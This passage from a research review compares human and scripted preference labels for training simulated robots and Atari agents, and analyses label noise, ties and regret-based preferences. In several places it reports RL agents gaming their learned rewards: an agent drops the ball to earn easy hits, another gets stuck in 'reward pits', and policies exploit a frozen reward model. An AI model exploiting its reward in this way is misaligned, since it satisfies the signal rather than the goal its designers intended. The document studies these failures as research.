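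Surprisingly, a random selection, which mixes pairs of both kinds, did better than either extreme on standing and walking. One possible reason is that people agree most readily when one clip is obviously better, and a reward model trained mostly on obvious cases may learn little about finer distinctions. Another is that the test had few high-agreement pairs. Only about 30 pairs in the first round reached even moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of around 0.5, so the crowd was fairly divided on roughly 70 of the "highest agreement" pairs. And because only 173 pairs were usable, the highest and lowest hundred shared 27 pairs. The result is a reason not to filter labels this way when agreement is generally poor, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen with 100 pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

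On walking, changing which hundred pairs the crowd's labels came from changed the score by 0.31, while replacing the crowd with the scripted teacher changed it by only 0.18. Human labels on the highest-agreement pairs no longer outperformed the scripted teacher's labels on randomly selected pairs, in either standing or walking. If a comparison of labellers also uses different pairs for each, the two effects are easy to confuse.

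### Full training

The researchers also trained policies through all ten rounds and continued to step 500,000. The table gives average normalized return, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 (0.12) | 0.56 (0.14) | 0.40 (0.18) |
| 0 to 190,000 | Scripted | 0.60 (0.19) | 0.54 (0.28) | 0.42 (0.27) |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.03) |
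| 190,000 to 500,000 | Scripted | 0.96 (0.03) | 0.91 (0.03) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| 0 to 500,000 | Human | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.71 (0.14) | 0.48 (0.13) |
| 0 to 500,000 | Scripted | 0.82 (0.21) | 0.77 (0.25) | 0.53 (0.19) |

Until the last round of labels, the policies trained on human labels and those trained on scripted labels have almost equal averages on every task. After it, the human-label policies average lower by 0.35 on standing, 0.11 on walking and 0.07 on running. On standing they barely improve, while the scripted-label policies nearly match the reference.

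The standard deviations in the table can't measure how much the ten runs differed. The average over all of training gives 38% weight to the first period and 62% to the second. For the scripted standing policies, the standard deviation of that average between runs could therefore be at most 0.38 × 0.19 + 0.62 × 0.03, or about 0.09, but the table gives 0.21. The figures are almost exactly consistent with each other if they instead describe how much normalized return varied over the course of training. So the table can't be used to test whether the two label sources differ by more than chance, or to show that they were equivalent before step 190,000.

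Read this way, the standard deviations also suggest that performance under the two kinds of labels differed over time, even though the averages are nearly equal. In the first period, the standard deviations are 1.5 to 2 times as large for scripted labels as for human ones. The policies trained on scripted labels started lower on all three tasks, as the first round showed, and must have made up the difference before step 190,000 for the averages to come out level. Metcalf and colleagues describe the learning curves as nearly identical up to that point. The averages are consistent with that for much of the period, but also with one policy being ahead early and the other later.

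This period still offers some support for the claim, possibly better support than the first-round result on running. In the second round of labels, matching on standing and running fell sharply from the first-round rates of 0.71 and 0.58, but the average returns stayed close until step 190,000. The reference had learned a good deal by then, so a floor effect is a less likely explanation. However, the two policies were no longer learning from the same pairs, which weakens the comparison.

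### Different labels, then different data

Each new round drew its pairs from the policies' own behaviour, so a gap at step 500,000 can come from the labels, the behaviour the labellers were given to judge, or both.

The matching rate for later rounds has the same limitation. The researchers calculated it by having the scripted teacher label the pairs the crowd had seen. It therefore measures agreement about the behaviour of policies trained on human labels, and policies trained on scripted labels may never have behaved similarly.

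The human-label policies may have been at a further disadvantage because the crowd labelled one shared set of pairs. A scripted teacher can label each run's own behaviour without human work. If the study used it that way, the scripted-label runs learned from their own behaviour, while many of the human-label runs learned from clips of another run's. That would matter more as the runs' behaviour diverged.

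The researchers could have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the data with fairly little extra work. They already had the scripted teacher's labels for the crowd's pairs, which they needed to calculate the matching rate. Using those pairs from all ten rounds, they could have fitted one reward model to the crowd's labels and another to the scripted labels, then trained new policies on each.

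### Why human labels fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the late gap to people guiding the policy less well once its behaviour resembles the target. People can easily tell two flailing figures apart if one briefly gets up, but they have more trouble with two figures that both walk. The scripted teacher can still detect a tiny difference in speed. The reward model trained on human labels would then be too coarse to guide the policy from a decent gait to an excellent one.

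The walking task fits this account best. People agreed with the scripted teacher less often in the last two rounds, at about the time the policies began to diverge. In the last round, people chose ties about as often as preferences on both walking and running, as one would expect if they often saw no difference.

Other results fit the claim badly. Agreement among the participants rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If people were finding the comparisons harder, they should have agreed less. The researchers conclude from this rise that choosing a preference became easier during training, yet they list among their main findings that labelling becomes more challenging as the policy improves. Both could be true of different tasks or pairs, but the study does not show which applies where.

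The account explains the standing task least well. The crowd increasingly preferred one clip over the other, and by the eighth round it agreed strongly on most pairs. Yet it matched the scripted teacher less often than on the other two tasks, and its policies fell short by far the most, at 0.61 against 0.96. When people agree with one another but not with the scripted teacher, they probably value something else consistently. The crowd may have had an idea of good standing that an upright torso at a certain height does not capture.

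Other user studies make this plausible. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed labellers each clip's total task reward above the animation to help with ambiguous pairs. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most labellers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because high-reward movements can look clumsy or indirect. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), the eight participants rated single stretches of behaviour and often gave different ratings to stretches with similar returns.

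If something similar happened with standing, the score of 0.61 partly reflects the measure used. Metcalf and colleagues scored their policies only by task reward, without asking people to judge the finished behaviour, so it is unclear whether the crowd would have been satisfied with how its policy stood. Their pictures of the trained policies show that a score can relate only loosely to a task's name. The policy that learned to walk from human labels actually runs, with both feet off the ground at once.

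The gap opened after the last round of labels, at step 190,000, and another possible reason for this timing is that both reward models stopped changing then. Each policy spent the remaining 310,000 steps maximising a fixed reward and could keep exploiting any flaw in it. Christiano and colleagues had found that fresh feedback during training guards against this. The crowd's reward models may have had more such flaws all along, which regular new labels kept in check until labelling ended. If so, people would still have been useful labellers late in training, and the mistake would have been to stop asking them. An experiment that kept collecting labels until step 500,000 could distinguish between the two explanations.

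### How weak was the agreement?

The claim depends on cases where agreement was weak, but Metcalf and colleagues describe the match between human and scripted labels as generally strong, and take it as a sign that scripted labels are a decent proxy for human ones. By that description, most of their experiment covers cases where the two agree fairly well. The clear exceptions are running in the first round, and standing and running in the second, where agreement dropped.

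Even the rate of 0.58 on running is hard to classify. If all the mismatches were random reversals, 42% of the labels would be wrong and the reward model would have little to learn from. But people hardly agreed with one another in that round either. With two equally common options, a kappa of 0.1 means that two people give the same label on 55% of pairs. A majority label is more consistent than one person's label, but many of the mismatches probably fell on pairs where the crowd had no strong view. A wrong label on such a pair harms the reward model less than a wrong label on a clear one.

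Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment or published a reply to it by October 2026. A useful follow-up could start from the first-round labels, if they are still available. It would fit separate reward models to the crowd's labels, the scripted teacher's labels and random labels for the same 173 pairs, then train the policies until the reference policy can actually run.

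## Other comparisons of human and synthetic labels in games and simulated robots

Metcalf and colleagues studied one simulated figure on three tasks. Four other studies trained policies on both human labels and a scripted teacher's labels, across many more robots and games. Christiano and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels in their original experiments. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018) continued that work with agents that first imitated recordings of a human player. An, Lee and colleagues (*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, 2023) and Yuan, Hao and colleagues (*Uni-RLHF*, 2024) trained their policies offline.

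| Study | Tasks | Human labels per task | Runs on human labels | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 8 robot tasks, 7 games | 700 (robots), 5,500 (games) | 1 | none |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 9 games | 3,400 or 6,800 | 1 | human mistake rate of 5–10% |
| An and colleagues | 10 robot datasets | 100 to 500 | 5 | none |
| Yuan and colleagues | 24 robot datasets, 5 games, 3 driving tasks | 2,000 (games) | 3 | 98% with experts, on one driving task |

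Neither figure in the last column measures how often people agreed with the scripted teacher. The 5–10% from Ibarz and colleagues covers only mistakes. It excludes cases where people wanted something other than a high game score, so people may have disagreed with the scripted teacher considerably more often.

The 98% in *Uni-RLHF* comes from a simulated left turn at a junction, for which the researchers labelled a reference set. Crowd workers first saw only a task description, then also five worked examples, and finally had their labels filtered for accuracy against expert answers. Agreement with the experts rose at each step. The final figure is high partly because the filter discards labels from workers who often contradict the experts.

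According to Yuan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues collected a small set of expert labels for *Preference Transformer* (2023), compared them directly with scripted ones, found that the two often disagreed, and warned that synthetic labels may mislead. The 70% matching rate in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* also comes from a direct comparison, but between a scripted teacher and an AI labeller.

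The four studies show where the choice of labeller changed the policy, and in several cases the researchers could work out why. Without rates of agreement between human and synthetic labels, the studies can't directly test whether policies perform alike when labels disagree.

### Instructions that resemble the reward

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a short guide to each task, which probably made some of the human labels closer to the scripted ones than they would have been without instructions. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving its centre to the right, and height was the tie-breaker. A contractor who followed this rule carefully was applying a rough verbal version of a reward function.

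The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques from the reward in the robot tasks, because human labellers can't see torque in a video clip. One of the authors gave the labels for two of the eight robot tasks.

An and colleagues labelled several of their datasets themselves. In one, a robot arm has to complete four kitchen chores in order, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. Their first rule was to prefer the arm that had completed more of the required chores. The task reward also depends on these chores, so labels based on this rule should match the scripted teacher's on many pairs.

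These choices are reasonable for testing a learning algorithm, but they make the studies less informative about people who have their own idea of good behaviour. The crowd in the walking experiment, for example, seems to have had its own idea about standing.

### When human labels help

Christiano and colleagues found human labels slightly less effective than scripted ones on most of the robot tasks. In the worst case, people had to give about twice as many labels to get the same result.

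The exception was the ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right. Human labels did much better than synthetic labels on this task. The contractors' instructions were to prefer an ant that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both ants were upright or neither was. The task reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

This is an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. An ant on its back can't run, so early in training it learns little from a reward for speed, but it can learn immediately from a reward for getting up.

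Something similar happened in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to pass other cars. The study's learning algorithm, A3C, explores largely at random and rarely passes a car, so scripted labels based on the score were little help. People rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their labels outperformed one trained directly on the game's score.

In Enduro, the human labels were probably useful because they differed from the scripted teacher's. If the contractors had matched the teacher on every pair, the policy trained on their labels should have been as poor as the one trained on the teacher's. A low matching rate can therefore accompany a better policy as well as a worse one.

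The advantage of human labels also depends on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues replaced A3C with DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each possible action. With scripted labels alone, their agent scored about 1,600 in Enduro, compared with 0 for the A3C agent. Human labels no longer had a clear advantage in this game, presumably because DQN didn't need the extra guidance.

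### When shaping goes wrong

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did better than scripted ones only in Beamrider, a shooting game, and they think shaping was probably the reason there too. Human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, again in large part because of attempts at shaping.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, an agent can go for a long time without scoring. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent stayed alive, although the game's score does not penalise deaths, and the agent learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. Dropping the ball then sometimes benefited the agent, because it could get an easy hit when play restarted.

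The annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference created what the paper calls "reward pits" in games that require a lot of exploration, where one might expect it to help. The agent repeated the same fruitless movement because the movement itself earned reward.

One likely reason shaping worked in Enduro but not in Pong is that a Pong agent can collect the intermediate reward without getting any closer to the goal. A car that keeps gaining on the car ahead eventually passes it, but a Pong player can return the ball indefinitely without winning a point. People who judge clips of under two seconds can't easily notice this, since each successful hit looks like good play.

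Ibarz and colleagues tested a competing explanation, random mistakes, by adding errors to the scripted labels. Errors at the rates they had observed in people made little difference in most games but considerably lowered performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes can therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but probably not the poor results in Breakout and Pong, which seem to have come from labels that the annotators gave deliberately and consistently.

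If the annotators had disagreed with the game's score on a random 10% of pairs, most of their agents would still have played well enough. But if that 10% had consisted entirely of pairs where one agent hit the ball and the other scored, the result might have been an agent that tries to hit the ball rather than score. This explanation is plausible, but the effect wasn't measured, because the study doesn't report how many labels involved such pairs.

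### Clips that are hard to judge

Human labels can also fail because people can't tell what is happening in a clip. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on human labels of 1.7-second clips from the game. It never got past the first level, and they suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing.

In most of the other games, training on human labels worked about as well as training on scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted labels. The researchers suspected that mistakes and inconsistency between contractors hurt performance. They also pointed out that contractors worked at irregular times. If many labels arrive at once, they all describe the policy at that moment, and other stages of training get few labels. This scheduling problem would not affect the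 rate at which human and scripted labels match.

In the study, longer clips provided more context and were more useful per comparison, but they were less useful per frame and took longer to judge. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this no longer took up most of the judging time.

Scripted teachers have a different weakness with short clips. They label a pair a tie when neither clip earns any points, which happened on a large share of pairs in games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. A person can still see, for example, that one agent is about to reach a ladder and the other is about to fall off a ledge. This extra information can help or harm, depending on the shaping problem.

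The later study, by Ibarz and colleagues, used clips of the same length but got a different result in Qbert, where human labels did about as well as scripted ones. They compared the rewards learned from human and scripted labels with the game's actual score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. Over 25 steps, only the reward learned from scripted labels reliably distinguished an agent that had covered one tile from an agent that had covered two. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards followed the score closely. A similar pattern appeared in Hero, another exploration game.

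This is the best example in the four studies of how human and synthetic labels could differ without much effect on the policy. If people often can't see the difference between one tile and two, they will disagree with the scripted teacher on many pairs. But as long as they don't consistently favour the agent with fewer tiles, a reward learned from their labels can still rank a good game above a bad one. In Pong, the extra value people placed on hitting the ball would add up over a long game instead of averaging out.

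The Qbert comparison included only one run with human labels. The agents had also imitated a skilled player before they received any labels, which helps a great deal in this game. An agent trained on these demonstrations and about 1,100 scripted labels did better than one trained on 6,800 scripted labels alone. Some of the similarity between the agents trained on human and scripted labels may therefore come from this earlier imitation.

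### The same game in three studies

The three studies that used Atari games share four of them, and their results disagree.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | similar or slightly worse | human labels clearly worse | human labels clearly better |
| Enduro | human labels better | similar | similar |
| Pong | similar or slightly worse | human labels clearly worse | similar |
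| Qbert | human labels failed | similar | human labels better, but uncertain |

No game gives the same result in all three studies. The studies differ in their algorithms, their use of demonstrations, whether training was online or offline, and who gave the labels, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. But one study isn't enough to conclude that an agent needs human labels to learn a particular game, or that it can't learn the game from them.

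Yuan and colleagues found that policies trained on crowd labels had higher average scores than those trained on scripted labels in all five of their games, and they describe crowd labels as consistently better. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, however, the differences were 2.1, 2.0 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between three runs. The difference in Qbert was large, at 11,302 with crowd labels against 8,171 with scripted ones, but the scripted runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2,400.

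In Breakout, the policy trained on crowd labels scored 33.5, while the one trained on scripted labels scored 3.0, which means it hardly learned to play. Yet scripted labels can teach this game. Agents trained on them scored about 20 points in Christiano and colleagues' study, or 50 with more labels, and an agent in the follow-up study scored about 100. Something about this set-up must therefore have made the scripted labels uninformative.

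Perhaps in many of the 2,000 pairs neither clip contained a broken block, so the scripted teacher had no basis for a preference, while people could still prefer the agent that got its paddle to the ball. The same habit had backfired in Breakout six years earlier. It may have been safer here because training was offline, and the agent had little opportunity to discover the trick of dropping the ball on purpose. The study doesn't test this.

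### Similar averages on recorded robot data

Yuan and colleagues also ran the largest comparison with simulated robots. About 100 crowd workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning compared clips from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for offline training. The researchers trained two types of reward model on these labels and on scripted ones. The simpler type scores each step separately, while the other uses a transformer to take earlier steps into account and learn which moments matter most.

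They then trained policies with three offline algorithms, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour in different ways. The table gives average scores over nine datasets for three running and hopping robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

| Algorithm | Reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | simple | 73.7 | 73.3 |
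| IQL | transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | simple | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | simple | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, crowd and scripted labels led to similar scores on average, but there were large differences in both directions on individual datasets. With the simple reward model, policies trained on crowd labels scored 17 points higher than those trained on scripted labels on one hopper dataset and 13 points lower on another. With the transformer, they scored 30 points higher on one hopper dataset (67.8 against 37.5) and 42 points lower on another (22.7 against 64.4). There were only three runs of each, so the two smaller differences could be due to chance, but the larger two are less likely to be.

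An average over tasks can therefore suggest that policies perform alike when they don't. Knowing that crowd labels do equally well on average across nine datasets is of little use to someone training a hopper on one of them. The claim about label agreement concerns similar performance on a given task, so the relevant results are those for each task, which are much less uniform.

The TD3BC results show most clearly why a bad result should not be attributed to the labels alone. With the simple reward model, TD3BC scored 23 points lower on crowd labels than on scripted ones, but with the transformer it scored 8 points higher on the same crowd labels. On one walker dataset, using crowd labels and the simple reward model, TD3BC scored 26 and IQL scored 78. The labels evidently contained enough information to train a good walker, but TD3BC with the simple reward model failed to use it.

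Some of these failures were also inconsistent across runs. On another walker dataset, TD3BC with crowd labels and the simple reward model averaged 74.5, with a standard deviation of 59. Two good runs scoring 109 and one failed run scoring 6 would give almost exactly these figures. Three runs are too few to tell how often such a failure happens, or whether scripted labels would have prevented it.

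The reward model could matter more than the labeller. On one hopper dataset, with the same crowd labels and policy algorithm, the policy scored 22.7 using the transformer reward model and 87.1 using the simple one. This 64-point difference is larger than any between crowd and scripted labels under IQL on these nine datasets. The choice of pairs also mattered. In a separate test with only 100 crowd labels on that dataset, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed raised the score from 43 to 63.

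Yuan and colleagues also tested a simulated robot hand and a four-legged robot in a maze, but these results are less informative about labels. With IQL and the simple reward model, the hand averaged 53.5 on scripted labels and 49.3 on crowd labels. Nearly all of this difference comes from one dataset where scores varied widely between runs. On four of the other eight datasets, the score stayed close to zero with every kind of label, and even with the task reward.

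An and colleagues describe a fault in the maze. The recorded robots head for a goal that changes from one attempt to the next, but the test always uses the same goal. When they corrected this, IQL's score on one medium-sized maze fell from 62 to 1.5. *Uni-RLHF* almost certainly used the uncorrected version, because its IQL trained on the task reward scored about 66 on that maze.

### "Should not be treated interchangeably"

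An and colleagues draw the firmest conclusion against synthetic labels. They compared their method, which trains a policy on preference labels without a reward model, with two methods that first fit a transformer reward model and then apply IQL or CQL. When they replaced human labels with scripted ones, their own method and the IQL version scored about the same as before, but the CQL version scored significantly lower. They concluded that human and scripted labels have different characteristics and should not be treated interchangeably.

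Two of the three methods performed about the same with human and scripted labels, so whether the two sources were interchangeable depended on how the researchers used the labels. If scripted labels were simply worse, the IQL version should have performed worse with them too, because it used the same type of reward model.

The similarity in the other two methods is also weakly supported. With human labels, the IQL version averaged 43 on one walker dataset, with a standard deviation of 40 over five runs. If the scripted runs varied as much, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two label sources would extend about 47 points in either direction, so almost any result would look similar. The study presents its scripted-teacher results only as averages in a chart, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

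*Uni-RLHF* partly supports the CQL result. With CQL and a transformer reward model, policies trained on crowd labels scored an average of 3.6 points higher than those trained on scripted labels. That advantage comes from a single hopper dataset, on which the scores were 53 with crowd labels and 2 with scripted ones. Without that dataset, scripted labels would be about 2 points ahead. Both studies therefore suggest that CQL can fail badly with scripted labels on some data, but not that it generally does better with human labels.

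The source of the labels may matter more for newer methods because they use so few labels. Luu and colleagues start with ten labelled pairs and infer labels for thousands of others by comparing video clips. If a person and a scripted teacher disagreed on one of those ten, many of the inferred labels could also differ. With 700 or 5,500 labels, the other pairs would usually outweigh a single disagreement.

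### Driving, and tasks without a reward

Most of these comparisons scored the policies with the same task reward that the scripted teacher had used. For its driving tasks, *Uni-RLHF* instead reported how often the car reached its goal, which was a measure less biased towards the scripted teacher. The task reward for driving had eight parts, including distance travelled, a bonus of 20 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 40 for a collision and a small penalty for every time step.

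| Driving task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turning left at a junction | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Other cars cutting in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Crowd labels did much better on the left turn, and also better than the task reward. In an example from the paper, the car trained on the task reward fails to slow down and hits the vehicle in front, while the car trained on crowd labels stops and waits. Waiting gives up the formula's reward for distance travelled, so in a short clip that ends before any collision, the scripted teacher may label the car that keeps going as better. A person can see that this car is about to crash.

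Crowd workers also reached 98% agreement with experts on the left turn, so careless mistakes were rare. The large gap in success rates probably arose because people's preferences differed consistently from the formula's labels. Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd's policy as more conservative. Its speeds support this only on the cruising task, where it drove about 8% slower than the policy trained on the task reward. On the left turn it was slightly faster on average, so it seems to have been better at choosing when to stop.

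All these comparisons leave out the tasks that most need human labels, because those tasks have no reward for a scripted teacher to use. Christiano and colleagues taught the hopper to do backflips with 900 labels, which they provided themselves in less than an hour. Yuan and colleagues taught a walker to do repeated front flips with 200 labels. The evidence of success in both studies is videos and pictures. Comparing human and synthetic labels on such tasks would require an AI labeller, and people to judge the finished behaviour.

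## How disagreement between labels affects the learned reward

The effect of a disagreement on the reward model depends on whether it is a random error, a near-tie that could reasonably go either way, or a consistent difference in how the labellers judge. In Pong and Breakout, people's consistent tendency to reward hitting the ball seems to have done more damage than random mistakes, although an agreement rate counts both in the same way.

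### Random flips

Suppose a labeller prefers the first segment of a pair with probability $p$, but accidentally reverses a share $e$ of all answers, whatever the pair. The label then favours the first segment with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. When $e$ is below one half, flips move every preference towards an even split but never past it. For example, a flip rate of 0.2 makes an 80% preference look like a 68% one. With enough labels, the reward model can still learn which segment is better.

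It needs more labels to do so, however. If $n$ labels compare similar pairs, the share that favours the first segment varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Flips hardly change this variation but shrink the signal by $1-2e$. To see the preference as clearly as before, the experimenter needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. One hundred labels are therefore worth about $100(1-2e)^2$ clean ones:

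| Flip rate | Clean labels that 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 16 |
| 0.42 | 2.6 |

This is an approximation for close pairs. Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, gives the more general result. For the difference in reward between two segments under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that remains after flips is a share

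$$(1-2e)^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

of what clean labels provide. The fraction on the right is 1 when $p$ is ½ and smaller otherwise. At $p = 0.9$ and a flip rate of 0.1, 100 labels are worth only 39 clean ones.

The formula also requires that flips be independent of one another and of the segments' content, and that many labels inform the same part of the reward. A large neural network that memorises individual labels will not average out the mistakes.

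The reward model has to account for flipped labels, but the standard loss doesn't. With a flip rate of 0.1, even a certain preference appears in the data as a 90% preference, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. Small differences shrink by about a fifth, and large ones can't exceed 2.2. Suppose segment A's reward is 2.2 higher than B's, and B's is 2.2 higher than C's. After flips, each of these gaps looks like 1.5, but the gap between A and C looks like 2.1 instead of 3.0. No set of rewards fits all three gaps, so the learned rewards can only approximate them. Christiano and colleagues correct for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but the correction is complete only if the real flip rate is 5%.

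If the 42% mismatch rate on the running task came entirely from random human errors, 100 of the crowd's labels would carry less information than three error-free ones. Either the mismatches followed some pattern, or the test was too insensitive to distinguish a useful reward from a useless one.

How often people in the crowd agreed with each other suggests that their mismatches with the scripted teacher weren't just independent mistakes, although the test may also have been insensitive. Excluding ties, two people gave the same label on only about 55% of pairs. Independent mistakes would produce that rate if each person were right on about 66% of pairs, but the majority vote of 50 such people would then be right on nearly every pair. The crowd's majority matched the scripted teacher on only 58%, so many of the mismatches probably came from ties, close pairs or a preference that people shared.

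### Simulated mistakes in control tasks

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested their faulty teachers on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each combination. They used an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and PEBBLE, which recalculates the reward of all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with correct labels, but often did worse when the answers were drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities or when one answer in ten was reversed.

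According to the formula, reversing a tenth of the labels should do about as much harm as losing a third of them, which seems too little to explain poor performance. The formula is only a rough guide here because the comparison is with an exact teacher, which always prefers the better segment, however small the difference. In online training, an early mistake can also affect which pairs the teacher labels later.

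Lee and colleagues adjusted the loss to allow for mistaken labels by training the reward model towards targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. In a test on the walker with 500 labels, this produced only marginal gains.

Ibarz and colleagues found that labeling errors at human rates made little difference in most Atari games. They used up to 6,800 labels, which at a flip rate of 0.1 would still be as informative as about 4,350 error-free labels. Lee and colleagues used at most 2,000 labels for their walking robots, so they could lose fewer to errors. The tasks and algorithms also differ, so the number of labels may not fully explain the difference in results.

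The teacher that uses Bradley-Terry probabilities makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. It picks the worse segment 38% of the time when the total rewards differ by 0.5 points, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The walking task gives at most one point per step, and segments last 50 steps. A policy that scores 30 points in a 1,000-step episode averages about 1.5 points per segment, so early in training this teacher is often close to guessing. Once the policy sometimes walks well, many pairs differ by 10 points or more, and the teacher almost always labels those correctly. Its error rate can therefore start high and fall during training.

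### Near-ties

Disagreement between labels usually does little harm when two segments earn almost the same reward, because a reward model that ranks them in the wrong order has made only a small error about their value. When labellers are evenly divided on such pairs, their opposite labels also tend to cancel out.

An exact scripted teacher always gives the same label to the same pair of segments, so the loss keeps falling as the reward model widens the gap between their predicted rewards. The model can then predict a clear preference between segments that differ only trivially.

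With a tie label ($y = ½$), the slope of the loss is $P - ½$, so training lowers the higher of the two predicted totals and raises the lower one until they are equal. The slope has a magnitude of 0.38 when the totals differ by 2, but only 0.05 when they differ by 0.2. A tie label therefore has the most effect when the reward model wrongly predicts a large difference, and discarding the pair would lose that correction.

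One teacher in Lee and colleagues' tests declares a tie when the total rewards of two segments differ by less than a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a segment of that length. If the policy earns 500 points in 1,000 steps, it averages 25 points per 50-step segment, so the teacher calls any difference below 2.5 points a tie. On the four-legged robot, this teacher's labels were more useful than exact ones.

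This result supports Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that ties gave the crowd an advantage in the first round. But a teacher that skipped pairs in which neither segment earned much reward also did better than the exact teacher on the four-legged robot. Skipping a pair doesn't make any learned rewards more similar, so some of the benefit may come from not forcing a choice between two poor segments.

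A large number of ties does not mean the labels were wasted, either. When Lee and colleagues selected the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about, the teacher declared more ties than when they selected pairs at random, but the resulting policies earned more reward.

People who always prefer the more upright figure will choose it even when two clips have the same speed, so their labels on such pairs will not cancel out.

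### Consistent disagreement

When labels are flipped at random, the error in the learned reward still shrinks as labels accumulate, but more slowly than it would without the flips. More labels do not remove a consistent disagreement between people and the task reward. If people value posture and the task reward doesn't include it, 100 labels give a rough estimate of how much they value it, and 10,000 give a precise one. With more labels, the learned reward moves closer to what people want but stays just as far from the task reward.

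People and a scripted teacher can disagree consistently even if they judge segments against the same goal. The loss in nearly all of this research assumes that people compare partial returns, the sums of reward within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions.

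Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward an agent can still collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The regret model replaces the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in regret, so the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

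The difference is easy to calculate in a delivery game from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a vehicle is five moves from the goal, so it can still earn at most 45 points. In segment A, it makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on each. In segment B, it makes two moves towards the goal.

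| Segment | Reward within the segment | Moves left | Best reward still to come | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, away from the goal | 0 | 7 | 43 | 2 |
| B, towards the goal | −2 | 3 | 47 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 88% of answers will favour A, while the regret model predicts that 88% will favour B. A scripted teacher always prefers A, but a person who understands the game and wants the vehicle to score as highly as possible may well prefer B.

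Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within its clip, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. This resembles the left turn in *Uni-RLHF*, where the policy trained on crowd labels learned to stop and wait.

This kind of disagreement does not necessarily make the policy worse. A segment's regret is the sum of how much worse each of its actions was than the best one available. Labels based on regret are therefore equivalent, under the standard loss, to labels from a scripted teacher whose reward is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the example, each move away from the goal would earn −1 and each move towards it would earn 0. A policy that maximises this reward always takes the best action, so it also solves the original task.

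People and a scripted teacher could then disagree on many pairs and teach the reward model different rewards, but still produce equally good policies. The reward based on regret may even be easier to learn from, because it shows at every step whether the agent is making progress. The contractors who preferred an upright ant to one on its back may have been judging in this way.

This equivalence holds only if the reward model fits the labels almost perfectly everywhere, and real reward models don't. When Knox and colleagues collected human labels in a grid game, the regret model predicted them better than the partial return model did. Learning with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. Treating regret labels as comparisons of partial return, as the standard method does, can therefore lead to worse policies in practice.

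### Perfect agreement can leave the reward uncertain

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret determine a reward function with the right optimal policies. Labels based on partial return can fail to do so if they contain no noise, if attempts at the task can differ in length, or if each segment is a single step.

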